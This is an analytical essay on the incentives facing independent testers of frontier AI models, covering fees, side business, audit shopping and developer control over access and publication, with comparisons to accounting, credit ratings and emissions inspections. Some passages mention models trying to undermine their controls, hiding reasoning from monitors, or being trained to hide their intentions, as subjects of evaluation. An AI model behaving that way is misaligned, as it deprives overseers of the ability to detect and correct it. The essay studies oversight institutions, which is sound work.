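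A ban on contingent fees covers less than it seems to. A contract might hold back the last 30% of a flat fee until the developer "accepts" the report, and a tester waiting for that money will be reluctant to argue over the wording. A flat fee is also contingent in practice if agreeable testers get more work afterward, and the ban does not cover that future work, V.

Pay that depends on findings can also reward harshness. Several AI developers offer bounties to outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards, but pay nothing for a report that the safeguards held. Bounties therefore help find faults, but a relying party cannot use them to judge how safe a system is. The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to refuse *any* reward that depends on their findings, which, read literally, would exclude bounties too.

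Finally, a tester can work unpaid and live on donations. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Donations pay for most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI. METR considers independent funding crucial to its freedom to choose the most promising research. A tester funded by donations loses no fee by criticising a developer, but it has to keep its donors interested. Donors may prefer dramatic risks to dull ones, in which case nobody pays for the routine checking that a hospital or an insurer might need.

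Apollo, by contrast, generally asks for a fair market price, on the grounds that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It treats this as an interim arrangement until other mechanisms become promising. The disagreement is partly about scale. Anthropic and Accenture's plans total at least $400 million a year, which is presumably far more than donors would give to AI testing. But many testers are small, and an article in Tech Policy Press warns that this makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they assess. Even if it charges a fair price, a small tester with two or three developers as clients is in a weak position to offend any of them.

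### Low first bids

Testers sometimes bid below cost for a first job so they can profit from later ones, a practice known as *low-balling*. Suppose a developer needs one test this year and another next year. Each test costs $800,000, and any tester new to the developer must also spend $400,000 learning its systems. Next year a newcomer would need to charge $1.2 million to break even. This year's tester, which already knows the systems, could charge almost as much and make about $400,000. Every bidder can foresee that profit, so competition for the first job pushes the price down from $1.2 million to about $800,000. The winner loses $400,000 in the first year and recovers it in the second.

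In the late 1970s the SEC and a commission set up by the American accounting profession worried that an auditor that took on a client at a loss would be beholden to that client until it had recovered the money. DeAngelo answered them in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). She argued that the early loss is a *sunk cost*, which the auditor cannot get back by behaving differently, so its judgement should depend on the profit still to come.

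In the example, a tester that finds a fault in the first year stands to lose V, its $400,000 profit in the second year. If a regulator banned bids below cost, the first fee would rise to $1.2 million and the tester would earn more, but V would still be $400,000 and the temptation would be just as strong. On DeAngelo's account, low-balling results from the advantage that an incumbent has over newcomers, so regulators who want to protect independence should look at that advantage.

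Her reasoning is sound for a tester that ignores sunk costs, but people often don't ignore them. The manager who persuaded a firm to accept a first-year loss will want the second year to go ahead, if only to avoid explaining the loss. A small tester may also have borrowed to cover the loss, and losing the client could then bankrupt it. A low price can also make the work worse without affecting anyone's independence. If a tester has bid $800,000 for a job that costs $1.2 million, its managers will look for tests to cut.

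It is unclear how common low-balling is in AI testing. The conditions for it exist, since a new tester has to learn a developer's internal tools and pass its security checks before it can do much. Transluce's six unpaid weeks at OpenAI, with a fuller assessment to follow, would be an extreme case of low-balling only if Transluce meant to recover the cost from OpenAI later. Accenture's planned investment is closer to DeAngelo's case. Once spent, the money is gone whatever the evaluators report, so the relevant question under her argument is how much future business Accenture hopes to get from Anthropic.

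### Selling other services to the same developer

A tester may earn far more from other work for a developer than from testing its systems. Suppose the test brings in $200,000 of profit a year, consulting brings in another $2 million, and both would continue for five years. If a harsh report would end the whole relationship, the consulting raises V, the profit the tester would lose, from $1 million to $11 million. If one false pass in ten comes to light, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the tester more than $110 million, compared with $10 million without the consulting.

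In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

Research on whether side business weakens financial audits has had mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies which bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. Also in 2002, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. Both results could be right, because a missing warning is an obvious mistake once the client fails, whereas an adjustment to profits is a matter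 of judgement that few outsiders examine. Most findings about a frontier model are more like profit adjustments, since they also depend on judgement and get little outside scrutiny.

Some services also leave the tester checking its own work. Desai argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is assessing. Selling remediation, the paid repair of faults, distorts a tester's judgement in two directions, because the tester gains by finding many faults in the first test and by finding in the second that the repairs worked.

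Selling data to developers creates a similar conflict. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) examined the financial incentives of private evaluators such as Scale AI, which has sold training data to developers and also ranked their models on secret tests. They warned that such evaluations can be biased even when the evaluator acts in good faith. Maini was affiliated with DatologyAI, which is also in the training-data business, though the concern does not depend on his affiliation.

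### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture's commercial ties with Anthropic go well beyond using Claude Code. When the two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff and a joint product for companies' chief information officers. Accenture also sells services built on Claude, promises customers "faster deployment with less risk" and advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

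A reseller has more at stake than an ordinary consultant. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe for some common use, they would endanger the firm's relationship with Anthropic and give Accenture's customers a reason to stop buying Claude from it. A promise from Anthropic not to retaliate would not prevent those lost sales, because they would result from customers' decisions.

Accenture as a whole does not depend on Anthropic, though Faculty, which leads the evaluation, may well come to depend on it. Even if all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion went to Accenture, that would come to $200 million a year, less than 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture also has other models to sell. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that the firm had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days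 before the one with Anthropic. If customers lost confidence in Claude, Accenture could move some of them to OpenAI's models, but the OpenAI partnership also gives it a stake in how Anthropic's main rival performs.

Anthropic presents the side business as an advantage, saying that Accenture knows how companies use AI and will bring that knowledge to its evaluations. Accounting firms used to defend their consulting work in much the same way. The argument has some merit, since a tester that has never seen a model at work in a bank might miss the ways it fails there. But Accenture also has a reason to keep quiet about Claude's failures, because it earns money from the work that teaches its staff about them.

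The main stated safeguard is Anthropic's general standard for independence, which covers equity and dependence but does not mention resale. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter go further and want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture would fail that condition. The letter appeared on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which compete with Accenture for this kind of work, so they have an interest in a rule that excludes Accenture.

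Hiring a different consultancy might not help much. Deloitte, one of the four biggest accounting firms, has a similar partnership with Anthropic that covers certifying 15,000 Deloitte staff and jointly developing products for particular industries. Firms this large have the staff to test at scale, but they are also the firms developers most want as sales partners.

### Apollo and Goodfire at OpenAI

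Specialist testers have side business too. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and a banner above the announcement of its pilot at OpenAI invites readers to try the product. Apollo says one of the pilot's four questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts to undermine its controls. Apollo is therefore assessing how well monitoring can work at OpenAI while offering its own monitoring product.

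It is hard to predict how selling Watcher, its own monitoring product, would affect Apollo's findings. If OpenAI were a possible customer, Apollo would have a reason to be lenient. But a report that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps might persuade other companies to buy a monitor. And if Apollo found that models can often hide reasoning from any monitor, that would count against Watcher too.

Apollo has published some details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Besides refusing contingent pay, it does not accept grants or investments outside its testing contracts from organisations it tests or expects to test. It removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being tested, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These rules are sensible and stricter than many companies would accept, but the published details do not mention selling products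 to a developer under test. A rule against selling Watcher to a developer during an evaluation, or for a year before or after it, would close most of the gap.

Goodfire is more entangled with OpenAI. According to the project description that Mowshowitz quotes, its researchers will use the company's own platform for their work at OpenAI, so a successful project would presumably be good publicity for the platform. Mowshowitz also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's recent reported interest also gives Goodfire an unusual reason to stay on good terms with it.

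### The European rules for auditing platforms

The European Union already has rules on fees and side business for a comparable market, the auditing of large online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society.

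The first draft, like most audit regimes, had the platform pay for its own audit. The Counter Extremism Project (2021), a nonprofit that campaigns against extremism, urged lawmakers to separate auditing from consulting, because auditors might give good results to protect their consulting contracts. The final text contains a limited separation. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rules, which an auditor must meet before it can take the work:

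- It must be independent of the platform and have no conflicts of interest with it or any connected company.
- It must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins, and must commit not to sell any for 12 months after it ends.
- It must not have carried out these audits for the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years.
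- Its fee must not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics.

If an audit ran from January to June 2027, for example, the auditor could not have sold the platform related services since January 2026 and could not sell any until July 2028. That two-and-a-half-year gap is long enough to cost a consulting firm significant revenue. But the ban covers only services related to the matters audited. A firm could audit a platform's handling of illegal content while advising it on tax, unless regulators treated the tax work as a conflict of interest under the general rule. The tax work could be valuable enough to make the auditor lenient.

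If the rules applied to AI testing, they would cover some current arrangements and miss others. Apollo could not sell OpenAI a monitor while assessing whether monitoring works there, and Goodfire would probably have to choose between assessing OpenAI's models and helping OpenAI's researchers debug them. Accenture's resale of Claude is harder to classify because when Accenture sells a bank a system built on Claude, the bank receives the service, not Anthropic. The 12-month ban might therefore not apply, leaving only the general prohibition on conflicts of interest. The parties could argue for years about what that prohibition means, so a rulebook for AI would need to mention resale explicitly.

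The 10-year limit is also generous. An auditor making a profit of $500,000 a year from a platform could still earn up to $4.5 million after its first year, and the platform chooses whether to keep it on. Under the detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2023, the platform must also check its own auditor's competence and independence, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains. Article 37 thus removes the crudest incentives but leaves the central one, because the platform still picks and pays its auditor.

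### What the platform audits have shown so far

Platforms published the first set of reports in late 2024. The biggest platforms mostly hired large accounting and consulting firms that already sold services to large companies. EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Specialists can win such work too, as Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a much smaller company that specialises in AI governance. There is little data for comparing fees, so it is hard to say whether any firm bid low to get into the market.

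Several platforms received a negative overall opinion in the first round. A negative conclusion on one duty is enough to make the whole opinion negative, even if the platform met all the others. Still, auditors who depended on platforms for their fees were willing to put unwelcome conclusions in documents that the platforms then had to publish. The law required a separate conclusion on each duty, which probably helped by making it harder to hide a failure in a favourable summary.

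By 2026 the audits had become regular business. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work at KPMG, describe a second annual cycle and additional audits under codes of conduct on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Their department is called IT Assurance & Advisory, so it sells both audits and advice. Article 37 permits this unless a platform buys both from the firm on the same matters within the prohibited period.

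This record is only partly encouraging for AI. AI testers have more room for leniency because they often have to decide for themselves what counts as a serious fault, whereas platform auditors test compliance with duties set out in law. Readers also cannot tell from negative opinions how many other faults the auditors missed or understated.

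## What happens when testers compete for developers

Competition pushes sellers toward whatever their customers want. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* points out that the customers for credit ratings are the issuers, who want higher ratings rather than more accurate ones. If competition is judged by how well it serves customers, it appears to be working when ratings rise. An AI developer that needs a clean report before a launch has a similar incentive, and each additional tester gives it another chance to get a clean report.

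Competition can lower standards even if every tester is honest, because a developer can collect results from several testers that happen to differ and publish only the most favorable. Punishing testers doesn't prevent this, since none of them has done anything wrong. Liability and backchecks address a different problem, which is that a tester may go easy on a developer for fear of losing the work to a rival.

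### How audit shopping works

A developer engages in *audit shopping* when it seeks out the most favourable tester or publishes only the most favourable report. Suppose five testers independently examine an unsafe system, and each wrongly passes it 20% of the time. The chance that all five find the fault is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one passes the system is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

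A developer that hired the testers one at a time and stopped at the first pass would pay for 3.4 tests on average. At $300,000 each, the tests would cost about $1 million, which is little compared with the revenue a frontier model can bring in.

Suppose that one system in five is unsafe and that each tester passes a safe system 90% of the time. If the developer hires one tester and must publish the result, a system that passes has about a 5% chance of being unsafe. If the developer can try up to five testers and publish only a pass, that chance rises to 14%. With no test at all, a reader would put the risk at 20%, so shopping for a pass removes most of the report's value, even though the testers are as accurate as before.

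Real testers' errors are not fully independent. If all five use similar methods and see the same material, they will tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case they would always reach the same verdict, so the developer would gain nothing by shopping around, and hiring more testers would not improve safety.

Now suppose the developer must list every engagement in a public register when it begins, much as medical journals ask researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A reader who sees two engagements and one published pass can guess that the other tester found a fault. Using the figures above, the chance that the system is unsafe is 31%, higher than before anyone tested it. With four withheld failures and one published pass, the chance is over 99%. The developer may still hide the reports, but this no longer helps it much with readers who check the register.

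The rule could be unfair to a careful developer that hires several testers to find faults and then fixes them, because a failure followed by a repair and a pass is a good sign. A register would therefore need to record what changed between tests. California's SB 53 is only a partial step, since it doesn't require developers to report every result.

Some shopping would also happen before there was anything to register. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market does not know which agencies saw a deal without being hired to rate it. An AI developer could similarly ask three testers how they would test its system and choose the one with the least demanding plan.

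### Models in which competition lowers standards

In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used a model of ratings shopping to explain a puzzle about the financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings, and so could shop for them, since the 1970s, yet upgrades had been more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. They proposed that shopping had become more worthwhile because the assets had become more complex. Each agency in the model gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the forecasts disagree more when the asset is hard to assess.

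The more testers disagree, the more a developer gains by shopping for a favorable score. Suppose a system deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100 and five honest testers score it with normally distributed errors. If the system is simple and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five scores will average about 62. If the system is complex and the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will average about 72.

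*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also allows agencies to lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets a private signal that is usually right. The agency sets its fee in advance and shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. An agency that gets a bad signal but rates the investment as good loses its future business if the investment defaults. It therefore inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds the value of the future business it expects to lose. This is the same honest-reporting condition as before, with the fee in place of V.

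This model has two kinds of investors. *Trusting* investors take a rating at face value and infer nothing from a missing one. *Sophisticated* investors understand everyone's incentives and suspect that an issuer with no rating is hiding a bad one.

Bolton and colleagues found that one honest rating agency serves the economy better than two. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a single agency calls a bad investment good 20% of the time, but with two agencies the chance of at least one good rating is 36%. An issuer offered one good rating and one bad one buys only the good one, raises the investment's price and sells to trusting investors. Sophisticated investors stay away, and the information in the bad rating goes unused.

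This result requires a large enough share of trusting investors, since nobody would shop for ratings if all investors were sophisticated. It also compares a single honest agency with two honest agencies. Two honest agencies are better than one that lies, and competition can make agencies honest by reducing the fee they earn from a flattering rating. But competition also reduces the future profits that an agency risks by lying. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, these effects cancelled out, and the single agency was again better.

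Their analysis of reforms applies directly to AI. If issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating, the agency has no reason to inflate it, but the issuer can still hide it. Ratings must also be published automatically to stop the shopping. Requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies would also work, and would let investors use both. AI testers' refusal of contingent fees therefore doesn't stop developers from hiding unfavorable results. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency paid in advance has little reason to spend money on accuracy, so someone would need to oversee its methods.

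### When competition makes certifiers reveal more

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, took a much more favourable view of competition. He modelled certifiers that learn a seller's private information and choose how much of it to share with buyers. In the markets he studied, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn.

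As a rough illustration, suppose there is only one AI tester, and it reports only whether a model passed. The developer of the safest model cannot show that its model is safer than one that barely passed, so it would gladly pay a rival tester that publishes full scores. Once that developer switches, a plain pass becomes less impressive, and the developer of the next safest model has a reason to switch too.

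The models differ mostly in their assumptions about nondisclosure. Bolton and colleagues observe that certifiers in models like Lizzeri's can commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose, whereas credit rating agencies make no such commitment. Lizzeri's argument also depends on buyers assuming the worst about a developer that publishes nothing.

Frontier AI testing meets the conditions that make shopping for ratings profitable in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, because test results are noisy and nobody has settled what a rigorous audit involves. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the rating agency lied. This is harder to tell in AI testing, because an AI model that causes harm may have changed several times since its test, so testers have even less to fear than the agencies in that model. On the other hand, METR and Apollo Research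 have promised in advance to publish reports on some of their work, which is a limited version of the commitment in Lizzeri's model.

Competition among testers is more likely to raise standards if insurers, large customers or regulators decide which reports to accept. An insurer with money at stake, for example, can ask to see every report and refuse cover if the developer says no. A member of the public who hears that an AI system "passed independent testing" is unlikely to ask for more detail, so economic models that assume trusting buyers seem more accurate when the public is the main audience.

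### Vehicle inspections in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete for customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Most garages also sell repairs, which are worth far more than the test.

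*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars passed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth rival.

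Bennett and colleagues ran several comparisons to rule out other explanations, such as garages clustering where drivers look after their cars, or mechanics with many neighbours learning better repair methods. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Rivals also did not affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

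The most informative comparison is between older and newer cars, because one way of cheating was harder on the newer ones. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's onboard computer before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. The rules allowed two unset indicators for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars, while the effect for the newer ones was close to zero. This small change in the test seems to have removed nearly all of the harm from competition, which is a good reason to settle the details of an AI test before the developer chooses who will run it.

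The study did not observe cheating directly, and the effect of competition was small compared with total leniency. Earlier studies of an older type of emissions test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Official supervision did not eliminate the problem. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of inspection stations and revoked 66 licences. This record is relevant to proposals for governments to license competing private regulators for AI.

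The comparison with AI has limits. AI testers can compete on price, and a developer that changes testers has to grant security clearances and explain its systems again, whereas a driver can switch easily. But an AI test requires far more judgement than reading a car's computer, which gives a tester more ways to be lenient without breaking a rule.

### Fitch's entry into credit rating

Credit rating is closer to frontier AI in the number of competitors. Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until Fitch expanded through mergers and new business. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this difference to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

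They found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. With controls for each firm's finances and other fixed characteristics, the effect fell to one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was one in 17.

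The ratings also became less informative. In one specification, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Shopping cannot easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all publicly issued, taxable American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer therefore could not avoid a bad rating by declining to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think that a new rival reduced the future profits that a good reputation brings, so L fell.

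Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition as Becker and Milbourn but found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. They suggest that something else about the industries where Fitch did well could explain the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to deal with this problem by, among other things, predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone. The effect on the level of ratings therefore remains in doubt. Bae and colleagues' result does not directly address the loss of predictive power, though a hidden difference between industries could conceivably explain that too.

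Evidence from other rating markets is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which S&P's entry into insurance company ratings, a market previously served by A.M. Best, improved the content of the ratings.

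They also cite evidence that competition improved the work of equity analysts, who recommend shares to investors. The investors who use those recommendations pay for them indirectly and find out fairly soon whether a forecast was right. Neither is true of frontier AI testing, so the corporate bond results are probably a better guide, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

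Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, has created a competitive market in AI audits. For each group, an auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an employer might well prefer not to publish a ratio that low.

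The employer must post a summary of its most recent audit, so an employer that disliked its result could commission another audit and post only the later one. An auditor has little room for leniency in the arithmetic, but the choice of data can change the result. An employer may sometimes rely on an audit that uses other employers' records, or on test data if there are too few real records.

Employers have published very few audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give job applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report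 cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has concluded that the law does not apply, or has an audit it chose not to publish.

Some audits seem to fall into the last group. Auditors told researchers in related interviews that clients had paid for audits and then kept the results private. If employers are more likely to withhold bad results, the published reports make hiring tools look fairer than they are. The interviews are evidence of selective publication, but not of employers trying several auditors to get a better number. Nobody seems to have counted how often employers do this.

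Enforcement has done little to discourage withholding. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city consumer protection department's enforcement of the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so few are likely to complain. A disclosure rule for frontier audits would need someone to look for missing reports without waiting for a complaint.

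### Too few testers at the frontier

Almost any competent statistician could calculate the ratios that Local Law 144 requires, but few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. A frontier developer therefore has less opportunity to shop for a lenient tester. If each tester independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does so is 67% with five testers and 36% with two.

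A shortage of testers can also make them more willing to report honestly, because V is smaller for a tester that can quickly replace a lost client. In the earlier example, a client worth $0.5 million of profit a year for five years gave the tester a V of $2.5 million. If other developers were waiting and the tester could replace the client within six months, V would be only $250,000, and the loss from exposure needed to make honesty more profitable would also be a tenth as large.

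This protection depends on the other developers still wanting to hire a tester known for harsh reports. The six companies in the White House accord will meet regularly, so each is likely to hear how a tester treated the others. A shortage also makes it harder to punish a bad tester. If one of five capable organisations proved lenient, the other four might lack the staff to take over its work, so a regulator would hesitate to disqualify it. Financial regulators have had a similar worry since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four very large audit firms. Scarcity therefore reduces L as well as V, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

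The more immediate danger is that developers, rushing to meet the accord's year-end deadline, will hire whoever is available. If an unskilled tester honestly but wrongly passes 40% of unsafe systems, the public is worse off than if the developer could choose the more favorable of two skilled testers' reports. The European code avoids this problem by exempting developers that can't find a qualified tester, but then nobody outside the developer examines the model.

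More testers will probably enter the market if demand lasts, and evidence from the New York garages suggests that newcomers need watching. New garages with no rivals nearby were slightly stricter than established ones. But each additional rival raised pass rates at new garages by 0.22 percentage points more than at established ones, perhaps because new garages were desperate for customers, as 40% of them stopped testing within a year. A new AI testing company with one developer as a client and a few months of money left would be under similar pressure. Early contracts that guarantee payment for a fixed term would relieve some of that pressure, and outside reviewers could check newcomers' first reports more closely than reports from established testers.

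## Access and the right to publish as a form of payment

A tester that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its permission, and donors cannot buy that permission elsewhere. The tester may also need the model's raw reasoning, records of its training, conversations with the people who built it and a lot of computing power. It will then need another invitation to test the next model. A developer that can withdraw all this has much the same influence over a tester as one that can withdraw a fee.

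### What access adds to the honest-reporting condition

METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of their models. METR uses these tokens for its general research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer that cut them off would slow work unrelated to its own models. OpenAI treats credits for using its models as a form of compensation, and said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered all its outside testers cash, credits, or both.

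Invitations also matter because testers deal repeatedly with the same few developers. Between August and November 2025, Apollo Research assessed two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The honest-reporting condition can take account of this. Let F be the profit a tester expects from future fees, A the value to it of future access, and q the chance that an unwelcome report ends the relationship. V, the expected loss from displeasing the developer, is then q × (F + A), and reporting a fault pays when

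p × L > q × (F + A).

Suppose a nonprofit charges nothing, so F is zero. One developer gives it free model use worth $1 million a year. Its donors give $8 million a year, partly because it has inside access to the leading companies, and losing this developer would cost it a tenth of those donations. Over five years, A comes to $9 million, more than three times what was at stake for the paid tester in the earlier example. If a false pass were discovered, all the donors would leave, so L is $40 million over the same period. If one false pass in ten is discovered, each false pass costs the nonprofit $4 million on average, so honesty is more profitable only if q is below about 44%.

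Many testers at nonprofits would report the fault regardless of such calculations. But the example shows that a developer can discourage criticism without threatening anyone, by leaving the tester unsure whether criticism will end the relationship.

Access is also harder to replace than money. A tester that loses a fee can look for another client, but one that loses access to Claude cannot learn from another developer how Anthropic trained it. The developer's choice of what to show also affects the findings of testers that do not fear losing access. According to the project description that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI only within one training run and the access the two sides have agreed. METR is therefore unlikely to learn of problems in other runs.

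### The silent exit option

METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that the need for good relations with companies had shaped the process. The terms included a silent exit option, which let a company drop out without public notice.

Suppose one company in five has a serious safety problem. Half of those companies withdraw when they see that the assessment is going badly, and a tenth of the sound companies withdraw for ordinary reasons such as a staff shortage. If withdrawals are public, a reader can calculate that a company that withdraws has a 56% chance of having a serious problem. If withdrawals are not disclosed, the reader has no reason to change the original estimate of 20% for any company. The published report also looks too reassuring, because only 12% of the companies that remain in it have a serious problem.

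There is still a reasonable case for letting companies withdraw silently. Participation was voluntary, and a company might have refused to start if it knew its withdrawal would make headlines. A tester trying a new kind of assessment could sensibly accept silent exits to get several companies to join. That argument is weaker now that six companies have publicly agreed to hire outside auditors or evaluators, because refusing to take part would itself attract attention.

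METR's confidentiality rules make its silence even harder to interpret. METR (2026) explained in February that its policy covers its relationships with developers as well as what it learns from them. Staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information, and they learn that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. They refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Some rules like these are necessary, because developers would share little with a tester that didn't keep their information confidential. But if METR stops mentioning a company, an outsider cannot tell whether the company has ended its access or the work is continuing under a codename.

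### From approval to redaction

The right to publish is valuable to a tester too. Donors, future staff and regulators judge testers by their reports, so a tester that can't publish has little work to show them.

OpenAI used to keep tight control over what testers published. Its 2025 post included excerpts from its agreements with them. One clause required testers to submit any publication for written approval, and another classed their work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester bound by both could not publish a report that OpenAI had blocked, or tell readers about the clause that let OpenAI block it. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular. By printing the excerpts, it at least let outsiders see these terms.

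Anthropic had a similar power until recently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but even an unused veto can influence what a tester writes, because a tester that wants to avoid a dispute may soften its draft before the developer sees it.

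The terms improved in the autumn of 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's six embedded evaluators could publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are similar.

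| Arrangement | Developer's power over the report | What the tester can tell readers about the limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Written approval before publication | Little, because the terms are confidential | OpenAI |
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | Veto and redaction | METR disclosed both powers and that Anthropic made no redactions | Jurkovic and colleagues |
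| METR's November 2026 assessment at Anthropic | Redaction of non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | METR |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Requests to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Requests to redact non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI granted or refused, and how that affected the conclusions | Transluce |

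Apollo Research calls the right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. This protection is easy to provide and gives away no trade secrets. If Transluce asks for training records and OpenAI refuses, readers will learn of the refusal and can trust the conclusions a little less.

The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable is harder to enforce. Suppose Apollo found that a new OpenAI training method taught a model to hide its intentions. That finding would be embarrassing, but it would also reveal a secret method, so OpenAI could ask to redact it for a legitimate reason. The worst findings are likely to concern new models and methods, which developers most want to keep secret.

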